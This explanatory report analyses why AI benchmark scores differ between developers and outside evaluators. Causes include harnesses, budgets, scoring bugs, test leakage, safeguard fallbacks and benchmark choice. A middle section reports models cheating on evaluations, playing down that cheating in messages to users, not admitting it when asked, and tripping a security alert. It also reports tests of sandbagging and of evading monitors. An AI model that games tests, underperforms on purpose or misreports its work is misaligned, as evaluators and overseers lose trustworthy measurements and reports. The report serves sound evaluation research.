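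In other comparisons, the harness had a large effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The same model scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, with the benchmark team's standard harness. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, the team confirmed a score of 78% in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. However, the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower in Claude Code than with the standard harness.

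An evaluator therefore can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators who want to judge the model itself test models with several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change. If customers will use the model and harness together, the evaluator can measure them as one system. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model can turn into tuning it to the test.

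### Reasoning effort and budget: o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved around 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

Gülen (2025) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said the higher score used "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, so o3 probably had far more time to reason, or more attempts, than an ordinary user would pay for. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported that Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had also optimized the released o3 for cost and general usefulness. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's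 o3*, noted that FrontierMath also had a different number of problems by then.

Any of these changes could have lowered the score, and the two published figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require running both the preview and the released model on the same problems, each with the December compute and with an ordinary budget. Only OpenAI could do that. Epoch AI had faced the same problem with the smaller o3-mini, where it listed similar possible causes and added, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*). The 25% may well have been a true score for the preview model, but it was a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

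Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, shows that the missing details take little space to report. It gives the full prompt and states that the model can run Python code, has a hard limit of one million tokens per question and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. If a developer provided the same details, an evaluator could copy the token budget or raise it to see whether the score climbs.

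A setting can also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss through the intermediary service OpenRouter, one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct reasoning effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Evaluators could detect a fault like this by checking how many tokens the model used.

### Tools: GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, tracks models' scores on SWE-bench Pro. To compare models fairly, it runs them all in Terminus-2, a plain harness with a command line and no specialized tools. OpenAI had reported higher scores for its GPT-5.4 models, so CAIS also ran them in the command-line version of Codex, which has its own tools. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives the scores OpenAI reported and those CAIS measured in each harness.

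| Model | CAIS, command line only | CAIS, with Codex | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Codex closed nearly all of the gap for the nano model, most of it for the mini model, and a little over half for the full GPT-5.4, leaving 3.0 points. With 731 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so gaps of three or four points could be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison would be a more sensitive test. Codex also manages context in its own way, so CAIS's runs don't fully separate the effect of the tools from that of the rest of the harness.

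The Codex runs served as a control, a test that should reproduce the developer's figure. CAISI has used control runs too. If the control matches the figure or comes close, the evaluator knows that its machines and scoring work, and can attribute the remaining gap to the setup it chose for its main test. A plain setup doesn't always produce a lower score than the developer reported. CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with Terminus-2, while Anthropic had reported 53.4%.

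Whether to allow tools depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and game simulators. ARC Prize kept these results separate because its human testers had no such help. Its policy is to keep extra tools off by default and declare any that it turns on.

### The set of questions

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from different sets of questions. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed every missing problem and 71.4% if it solved them all. The omission could explain a gap of about three points, but not ten.

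Benchmark owners also correct their questions. In June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a developer used the old version and an evaluator used the new one, the evaluator's score could be higher even though the model hadn't changed. Both sides can avoid this by comparing results only on the questions the two versions share. They don't need to run the model again if they kept the result for each question.

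### The scoring code: Reflection 70B

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. He built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from Glaive, a startup run by Sahil Chaudhary. Outside researchers struggled to reproduce its reported scores, and some people accused Shumer of fraud. Nearly a month later Chaudhary published a post-mortem. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the old and new figures.

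| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |

Chaudhary had found a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an external API and inflated some scores, including those on MATH and GSM8K. He released the model weights, training data and evaluation code for others to check. This was the right evidence for a scoring dispute, but it came too late to convince everyone. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, objected that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the original scores although at least four had changed. Another critic pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train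 a replacement model. A checksum of the weights, published at launch, would have settled whether he had done so.

Scoring code can cause large gaps without anyone cheating. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which identical copies of Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one program and 48.8 with another, because the programs used different prompts and extracted answers differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a program that took the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its final answer, which put the model's score 48 points away from those of its peers.

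The benchmark's grading can also be wrong. Carlini noticed that CORE-Bench penalized Opus 4.5 for tiny rounding differences and for valid readings of vague tasks. The benchmark's team checked the answers by hand, marked eight more tasks correct and removed another that had become impossible, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. Few of these errors had been visible when the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks. Reading a strong model's failures by hand is therefore worthwhile for evaluators, particularly when the developer's score is higher than their own.

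### Training on the test questions

A model that has seen the test questions in training will get the same inflated score whoever runs the test, so matching every setting can't expose the problem. An evaluator can detect it by changing the questions or looking for signs that the model has memorized them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) identifies test questions that models have memorized and estimates how much they raise scores. Its main examples come from base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems word for word this way, along with their reference solutions. Marking every such question wrong lowered ERNIE's average across 20 benchmark entries from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved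 it from first to last among four models. This correction is rough, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, and the method misses questions that a model has memorized only in paraphrase.

The evidence on finished models is less direct. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses hidden tests to grade models on command-line tasks. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying the singers' ranges. When the researchers prompted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. This example proves little, because a model could have learned such ranges from a music textbook. But an earlier audit had found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it, which is much harder to explain as a good guess. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent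 hidden rules on 14.3% of them, compared with 1.6% for its predecessor, K3.

Making small changes to familiar tasks gives weaker evidence. On altered versions of 89 programming tasks, K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The two drops are similar, and the altered tasks may simply be harder.

Outside evaluators can't yet rely on statistical tests to determine whether benchmark data leaked into a model's training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that current methods solved only 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%. The best evidence is therefore the developer's own training data and its record of what it removed.

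According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems and can see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI arranged to hold out. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But if one of its models did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI can see than on equally hard holdout problems, training on the test would be one of the most likely explanations.

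### From symptom to cause

A gap often has several causes, so the search should continue after finding one that explains part of it. CORE-Bench's original 42% score was too low because of both the harness and the grading. The symptoms below suggest where to start.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's score belongs to a preview or an "experimental" entry | Model version | Run the released model and the developer's version in the same setup |
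| Scores for a downloadable model vary from host to host | Faulty hosting | Rerun on the developer's own hosted copy |
| The model works out the same things again at every step, or forgets early moves | Harness | Rerun the same tasks with the provider's memory settings on |
| Many attempts hit the token limit | Budget | Raise the limit and see whether the score climbs |
| The score is the same at every effort level | The effort setting never reached the model | Compare how many tokens the model used at each level |
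| The model does much better in the developer's own product | Tools or harness | Do a control run in that product, then add its tools one at a time |
| The totals differ, but the scores on shared questions agree | Question set | Match results by question identifier and benchmark version |
| Many answers are empty or unreadable, or correct answers get no credit | Scoring code | Mark one set of saved answers with both programs and read the disagreements |
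| The score falls sharply on reworded questions, or the model states rules that nobody gave it | Training on the test questions | Change a hidden rule and see whether the model follows the old one, then ask what the developer removed from its training data |

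## When cheating or safeguards prevent a clean measurement

Comparing two setups part by part works only if the evaluator has a score to compare. After two launches in June 2026, evaluators had several widely differing scores and no obvious way to choose between them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. About two weeks later, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

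### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The model gets six runs at each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

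METR's standard method counts a cheating run as a failure. For Sol, METR (2026) also tried the two alternatives and published all three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would have failed without cheating |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | Sol would have succeeded without cheating |
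| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol is as good at the tasks it cheated on as at similar ones |

None of these assumptions is safe. A model may cheat because it is stuck, or because cheating is quicker than solving a task it could have solved, and a successful cheat does not show what honest work would have produced. The choice of assumption matters a great deal. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

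The estimates are so far apart because of how the curve behaves beyond the longest tasks. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks has a time horizon of ten hours. Suppose it cheated on some of the ten-hour tasks, and counting those runs as successes raises its success rate there to 75%. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so every tenfold increase in length divides the odds of success by the same factor. The odds would now fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at ten hours, so they would reach 1 to 1 only at 100 hours. Rescoring a quarter of the ten-hour runs would therefore multiply the time horizon by ten, to a length far beyond any task the model attempted.

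METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Two of Sol's three estimates are well above that, as is much of the interval around the third. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR concluded that none of the three was a robust measurement.

METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It also judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

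This judgment is reasonable, but it is weaker than a measurement would have been. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had to approve METR's text before publication. The trend is also little help in spotting a model that has jumped ahead of it, which is the case an evaluator would most want to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below High, the level under Critical, whereas METR judged only that Sol is below Critical. OpenAI did not dispute the finding about cheating, and suggested that the behavior may come from training intended to make the model more persistent.

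### How common cheating is

CAISI and UK AISI both searched their own test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how CAISI used an AI tool to look for runs in which a model succeeded by cheating, either by obtaining the solution or by satisfying the automatic grader without really doing the task. On two public benchmarks, one for hacking and one for programming, each kind of cheating CAISI found accounted for between 0.1% and 0.3% of runs. The figure was 4.8% on an internal hacking benchmark, and all of these figures are lower bounds.

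UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, counting both successful and failed attempts. According to OpenAI's system card, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and its predecessor GPT-5.5 in 15%. UK AISI had set up one task wrongly, which made it impossible, and Sol's efforts to get around the problem triggered a security alert on the institute's systems.

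The two institutes also define cheating differently. UK AISI counts actions that are outside a task's scope or against its rules. CAISI counts any solution that exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how it works, even if no rule forbids it. CAISI reasons that such a solution spoils the measurement regardless of what the model understood. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task scores lower than one that exploits them.

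METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness, while UK AISI found slightly less cheating by Sol than by GPT-5.5. But the two used different tasks, and METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore depends on the whole setup, just as a score does. The evidence on whether stronger models cheat more is mixed. UK AISI found no clear trend, but NIST cites research by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible tasks.

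The overall cheating rate is a poor guide to how much cheating distorts a measurement. If a model cheats on 2% of runs, its score barely changes when those runs are spread over many easy tasks, but when they include every run on the few longest tasks, the evaluator loses the part of the test that distinguishes the strongest models.

Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem. When UK AISI did so, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not reliable evidence either. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and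 then took it anyway.

Access to a model's reasoning still helps evaluators detect cheating. In a UK AISI test that gave models impossibly high targets, Sol often played down its cheating in its final message to the user but called it cheating in its reasoning. In another UK AISI test, monitors that could read Sol's reasoning caught unwanted behavior much more reliably than monitors that saw only its actions. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand and also uses an automated monitor. The institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

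A model could also score too low by recognizing a test and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's system card acknowledges that Sol could be either less aware of tests or less likely to show that awareness. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had helped METR judge sandbagging unlikely. That method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade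 its monitors, so they show that Astra can do this, not that it is inclined to.

### Claude Fable 5's refusals and substitutions

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the public could not use, but adds classifiers that screen each prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, which most evaluators used, Fable 5 refused them unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

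Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch with the fallback to Opus 4.8 on, and published one score that combined both models' results. Fable 5 came first on its index with 64.9, and the fallback was used on about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis separately reported that the rate varied by subject, with 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and 2% on tasks from ordinary professional work.

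On Humanity's Last Exam, the blended score was 53%, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. But 9% of the questions triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's own score is quite uncertain. If Opus 4.8 got all of those questions right and Fable 5 would have got them all wrong, Fable 5's own score would be 44%, which would erase its lead. In the reverse case, it would be 62%. Neither extreme is likely, but the blended score alone can't rule them out.

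Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that the company turned on the fallback for the first set because the model refused so many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity. The second set counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index was almost the same in both sets, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, it scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th.

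The gap of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused. Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the 93.18% score published under Fable 5's name. Anthropic reported 94% on GPQA Diamond, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An evaluator who compared only these two scores would think the developer's result had been reproduced.

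On some tests, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims about the underlying model. Mowshowitz lists a score of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. A test with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on would have measured only Opus 4.8.

Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of long professional tasks that UC Berkeley RDI co-leads, according to Snorkel AI. It separated Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's by running Fable 5 in Claude Code, which recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer. It reported that safeguards intervened on about 35% of tasks.

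| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | Not given |

The first row is the clearest measure of Fable 5's own ability because it can be compared with the other models' scores. But it covers only subjects that the classifiers did not affect, so it doesn't measure ability in much of science. The rows are also slightly inconsistent. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of the tasks, the combined score would be 21.0%, so the published figures may be based on different task counts.

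ARC Prize published no score at launch because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize uses its semi-private questions only with providers that agree to retain nothing, so it declined to run its verified tests. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

A score that includes safeguards can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic temporarily suspended Fable 5 after a US government order, then re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, tested both versions. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on the part of its software benchmark about diagnosing faults in running systems. It fell by only two points on the part about connecting systems, and the change on a separate benchmark of agent work was within the margin of error.

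### Which number answers which question

By September, Vals AI was publishing both kinds of score side by side. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that weaker models helped on 195 of SRE Bench's 262 tasks. Converting the report's percentages into task counts gives three possible scores, which match METR's three ways of treating cheating.

| Treatment of assisted tasks | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
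| Include the weaker models' work | 60 of 262 | 22.90% |
| Count as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.69% |
| Leave out | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

The 22.90% is the relevant score for a customer who uses the fallback, and the 10.69% for one who has turned it off. Someone comparing Fable 5.1's ability with a rival's could start from the 41.8%, but would need the rival's score on the same 67 tasks, since those may be easier than the rest.

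None of these numbers is right for judging how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed. For that, refusals should not count as failures. On its test of hands-on biological knowledge, OpenAI reports both the ordinary score and a score that counts every refusal or partial answer as a success. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the first and 83.8% on the second. OpenAI's warning level is 80%, so the model crossed it only when refusals and partial answers counted as successes. Counting refusals as successes probably overstates the model's ability, but that is the safer error when the aim is to rule out a danger.

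The Batch objects that a score measured without safeguards describes a model the public can't use. That is a good reason for buyers to ignore it, but for a security agency that score is the most useful one, because attackers look for ways around safeguards and Anthropic can change them at any time.

To check a developer's figure, an evaluator needs to test the same model version with the same safeguards the developer used. If Anthropic's 94% came from a model without classifiers, neither of Vals AI's scores for Fable 5 can be used to check that figure.

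### Access, logs and what to publish

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by setting up their software carefully. According to *Fallbacks*, a page of UK AISI's documentation for its widely used evaluation program Inspect, the program treats a refusal as an ordinary answer by default. The refusal then typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure. Evaluators can instead make a refusal stop the run with an error, and Inspect records which model produced each answer. The fallback works only through Anthropic's own interface. Evaluators who use the same model through another cloud provider get a warning and then plain refusals, so two honest teams could get scores as far apart as Vals AI's two GPQA results.

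Evaluators need the developer's help with other problems. Testing a version without safeguards avoids refusals, and access to raw reasoning makes cheating easier to spot. UK AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to the models' reasoning. An agreement not to retain prompts would have let ARC Prize test Fable 5 at launch.

METR had the first two of these for Sol but still could not produce a clean measurement, because it lacked a set of long tasks that the model could not cheat on. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. METR could do that and rerun the tests, but an evaluation normally takes it at least one to two weeks, and UK AISI warns that pressure to keep up with releases may leave evaluators without time to check their results properly.

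If no number is robust, the evaluator should publish all the estimates, explain how it treated the affected runs in each, and say plainly that none is reliable. METR did this for Sol. It also gave the conclusion it was still willing to draw and its evidence, and disclosed that some of the evidence came from OpenAI. Counts of assisted tasks, like those from Vals AI, are also useful because they let readers work out the alternatives themselves. Averaging the estimates would be a mistake, because the average of 11 hours and 270 hours doesn't correspond to any assumption about what the model can do.

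An evaluator with no score to publish should say so and explain why. In its policy, ARC Prize promises to do this when it has to omit a result for one of a model's reasoning levels. METR lists some of the recent models that have no time horizon yet and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

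## Testing a claim on benchmarks the developer did not choose

A launch post's overall claim can be wrong even if every score in it is accurate, because the developer chose the tests. Companies work hardest on the benchmarks they follow, and then report those benchmarks. An evaluator who reruns the same tests may get the same scores without learning how the model does on others.

To check the overall claim, the evaluator needs tests that the developer did not pick. Ideally, some are held out, meaning the developer has never seen the questions, and the evaluator settles on the list before seeing any results. CAISI (2026) took this approach with DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded in May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own figures as implying a gap of about two months.

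### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), claims that at maximum reasoning effort the model outperforms all earlier open models on reasoning benchmarks and "matches state-of-the-art closed models on many metrics". According to the newsletter post *Model Drop*, V4 Pro had the best score of any model DeepSeek compared on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. DeepSeek also reported a weaker result on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests recall of facts, where V4 Pro scored 57.9% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6%.

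CAISI inferred the two-month figure from these scores, on which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released about two months earlier. DeepSeek itself was more modest, writing in a passage Willison quotes that V4 Pro falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap "feels further". CAISI's eight-month estimate therefore conflicts more with the impression given by DeepSeek's scores than with what DeepSeek wrote.

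### How CAISI ran the evaluation

Anyone can download V4 Pro, so CAISI ran it on cloud servers it controlled and didn't reveal its private questions to DeepSeek. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum thinking, and kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored many points lower on ARC-AGI-3 without its earlier reasoning.

CAISI then ran GPQA Diamond as a control and got 90%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported. Faulty hosting or a wrong setting is therefore unlikely to explain V4 Pro's weaker results on other tests. But a good score on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that the setup also works for agent tasks, in which the model runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps.

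For those tasks, CAISI used the plain harness that comes with UK AISI's Inspect program and gave every model the same budget of one million weighted tokens per task on two benchmarks and 500,000 on a third. The weighted total is all output tokens, plus 23% of new input tokens, plus 2% of all input tokens, including text the model rereads. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads a million tokens of new material. If it resends the conversation at every step and its total input reaches 20 million tokens, it has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, close to the one-million limit.

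CAISI had also committed in advance to its whole suite of nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
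| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | Not given | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
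| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined ability score | All five domains | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI built PortBench and has not released it. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are ARC Prize's "semi-private" set, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was one point behind on GPQA Diamond. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. An evaluator who picked benchmarks after seeing these numbers could have made DeepSeek look either level with Opus 4.6 or far behind it. Committing to the suite in advance prevents this.

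One chart in CAISI's report compares the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with only those from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The full table is a better guide because it also includes the benchmarks on which V4 Pro does not lag.

### Turning nine scores into one lag

CAISI combines the scores with a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. In the simple version that CAISI uses, the probability that model i solves task j is

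p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are 1 to 12.5, a probability of about 7%. CAISI's later report on another model gives the scale more exactly, as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points. On that scale the ratio is about 14, and V4 Pro's probability still rounds to 7%.

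The same ratio has very different effects on hard and easy tasks.

| GPT-5.5 solves the task | V4 Pro is expected to solve it |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 7% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 42% of the time |
| 99% of the time | 89% of the time |

When strong models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, a large difference in ability shows up as a gap of only a few points. All four models scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those scores are little help in telling which model is ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September for this reason, calling it saturated. A developer that reports many such benchmarks can make its model look level with the frontier, even if it did not choose them for that purpose.

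CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date to express gaps in ability as months. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The trends for leading American and Chinese models are also roughly eight months apart.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If so, the estimate should be the same whichever questions it comes from, a property that the glossary of Stata, a statistics program, describes for human test-takers. V4 Pro does not fit this assumption well, since it beats Opus 4.6 at competition mathematics but loses badly at agent tasks. Its 800 points are an average over CAISI's mix of tests, and a different mix would give a different number. The ±28 margin covers only the statistical uncertainty of the fit, not the uncertainty over which benchmarks belong in the suite.

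### Does the eight-month lag hold up?

Some of the lag comes from how CAISI weights benchmarks. It gives each of the five domains equal weight and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. If only the nine benchmarks in the table are counted, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each get 20% of the weight because each is the only benchmark in its domain, while each mathematics test gets less than 7%. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most together get half the weight.

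Plain averages give a rough idea of how much this matters. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 4.8 percentage points if every benchmark counts equally and by 7.7 points if every domain counts equally. CAISI's choice is still defensible, because counting benchmarks equally would give a third of the weight to three very similar tests of school mathematics. A more specific weakness is that V4 Pro's hacking score came from a subset of the 285 challenges, from which CAISI estimated the full result with its scoring model.

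Critics also object that outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks, which strongly affect the result. Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of only 1.4 points on the other seven tests, and most of that gap comes from the hacking score. This dependence is clearer in an earlier CAISI evaluation, published in December 2025, because its table includes GPT-5.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (December 2025 table) | V4 Pro (May 2026 table) |
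|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |

V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four benchmarks that appear in both tables. CAISI's conclusion that the two models perform similarly must therefore come mainly from the other five, for which neither table gives GPT-5's scores. Outsiders could run GPT-5 on the three public ones but not on PortBench, and they would need ARC Prize's cooperation for ARC-AGI-2.

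V4 Pro's larger deficit on PortBench, the held-out software engineering benchmark, does not show that DeepSeek trained the model on the public tests. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public benchmark and 16 on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini's deficit grew by a similar amount, from 6 points to 19. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini also scored within four points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks run on both. PortBench may be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones better.

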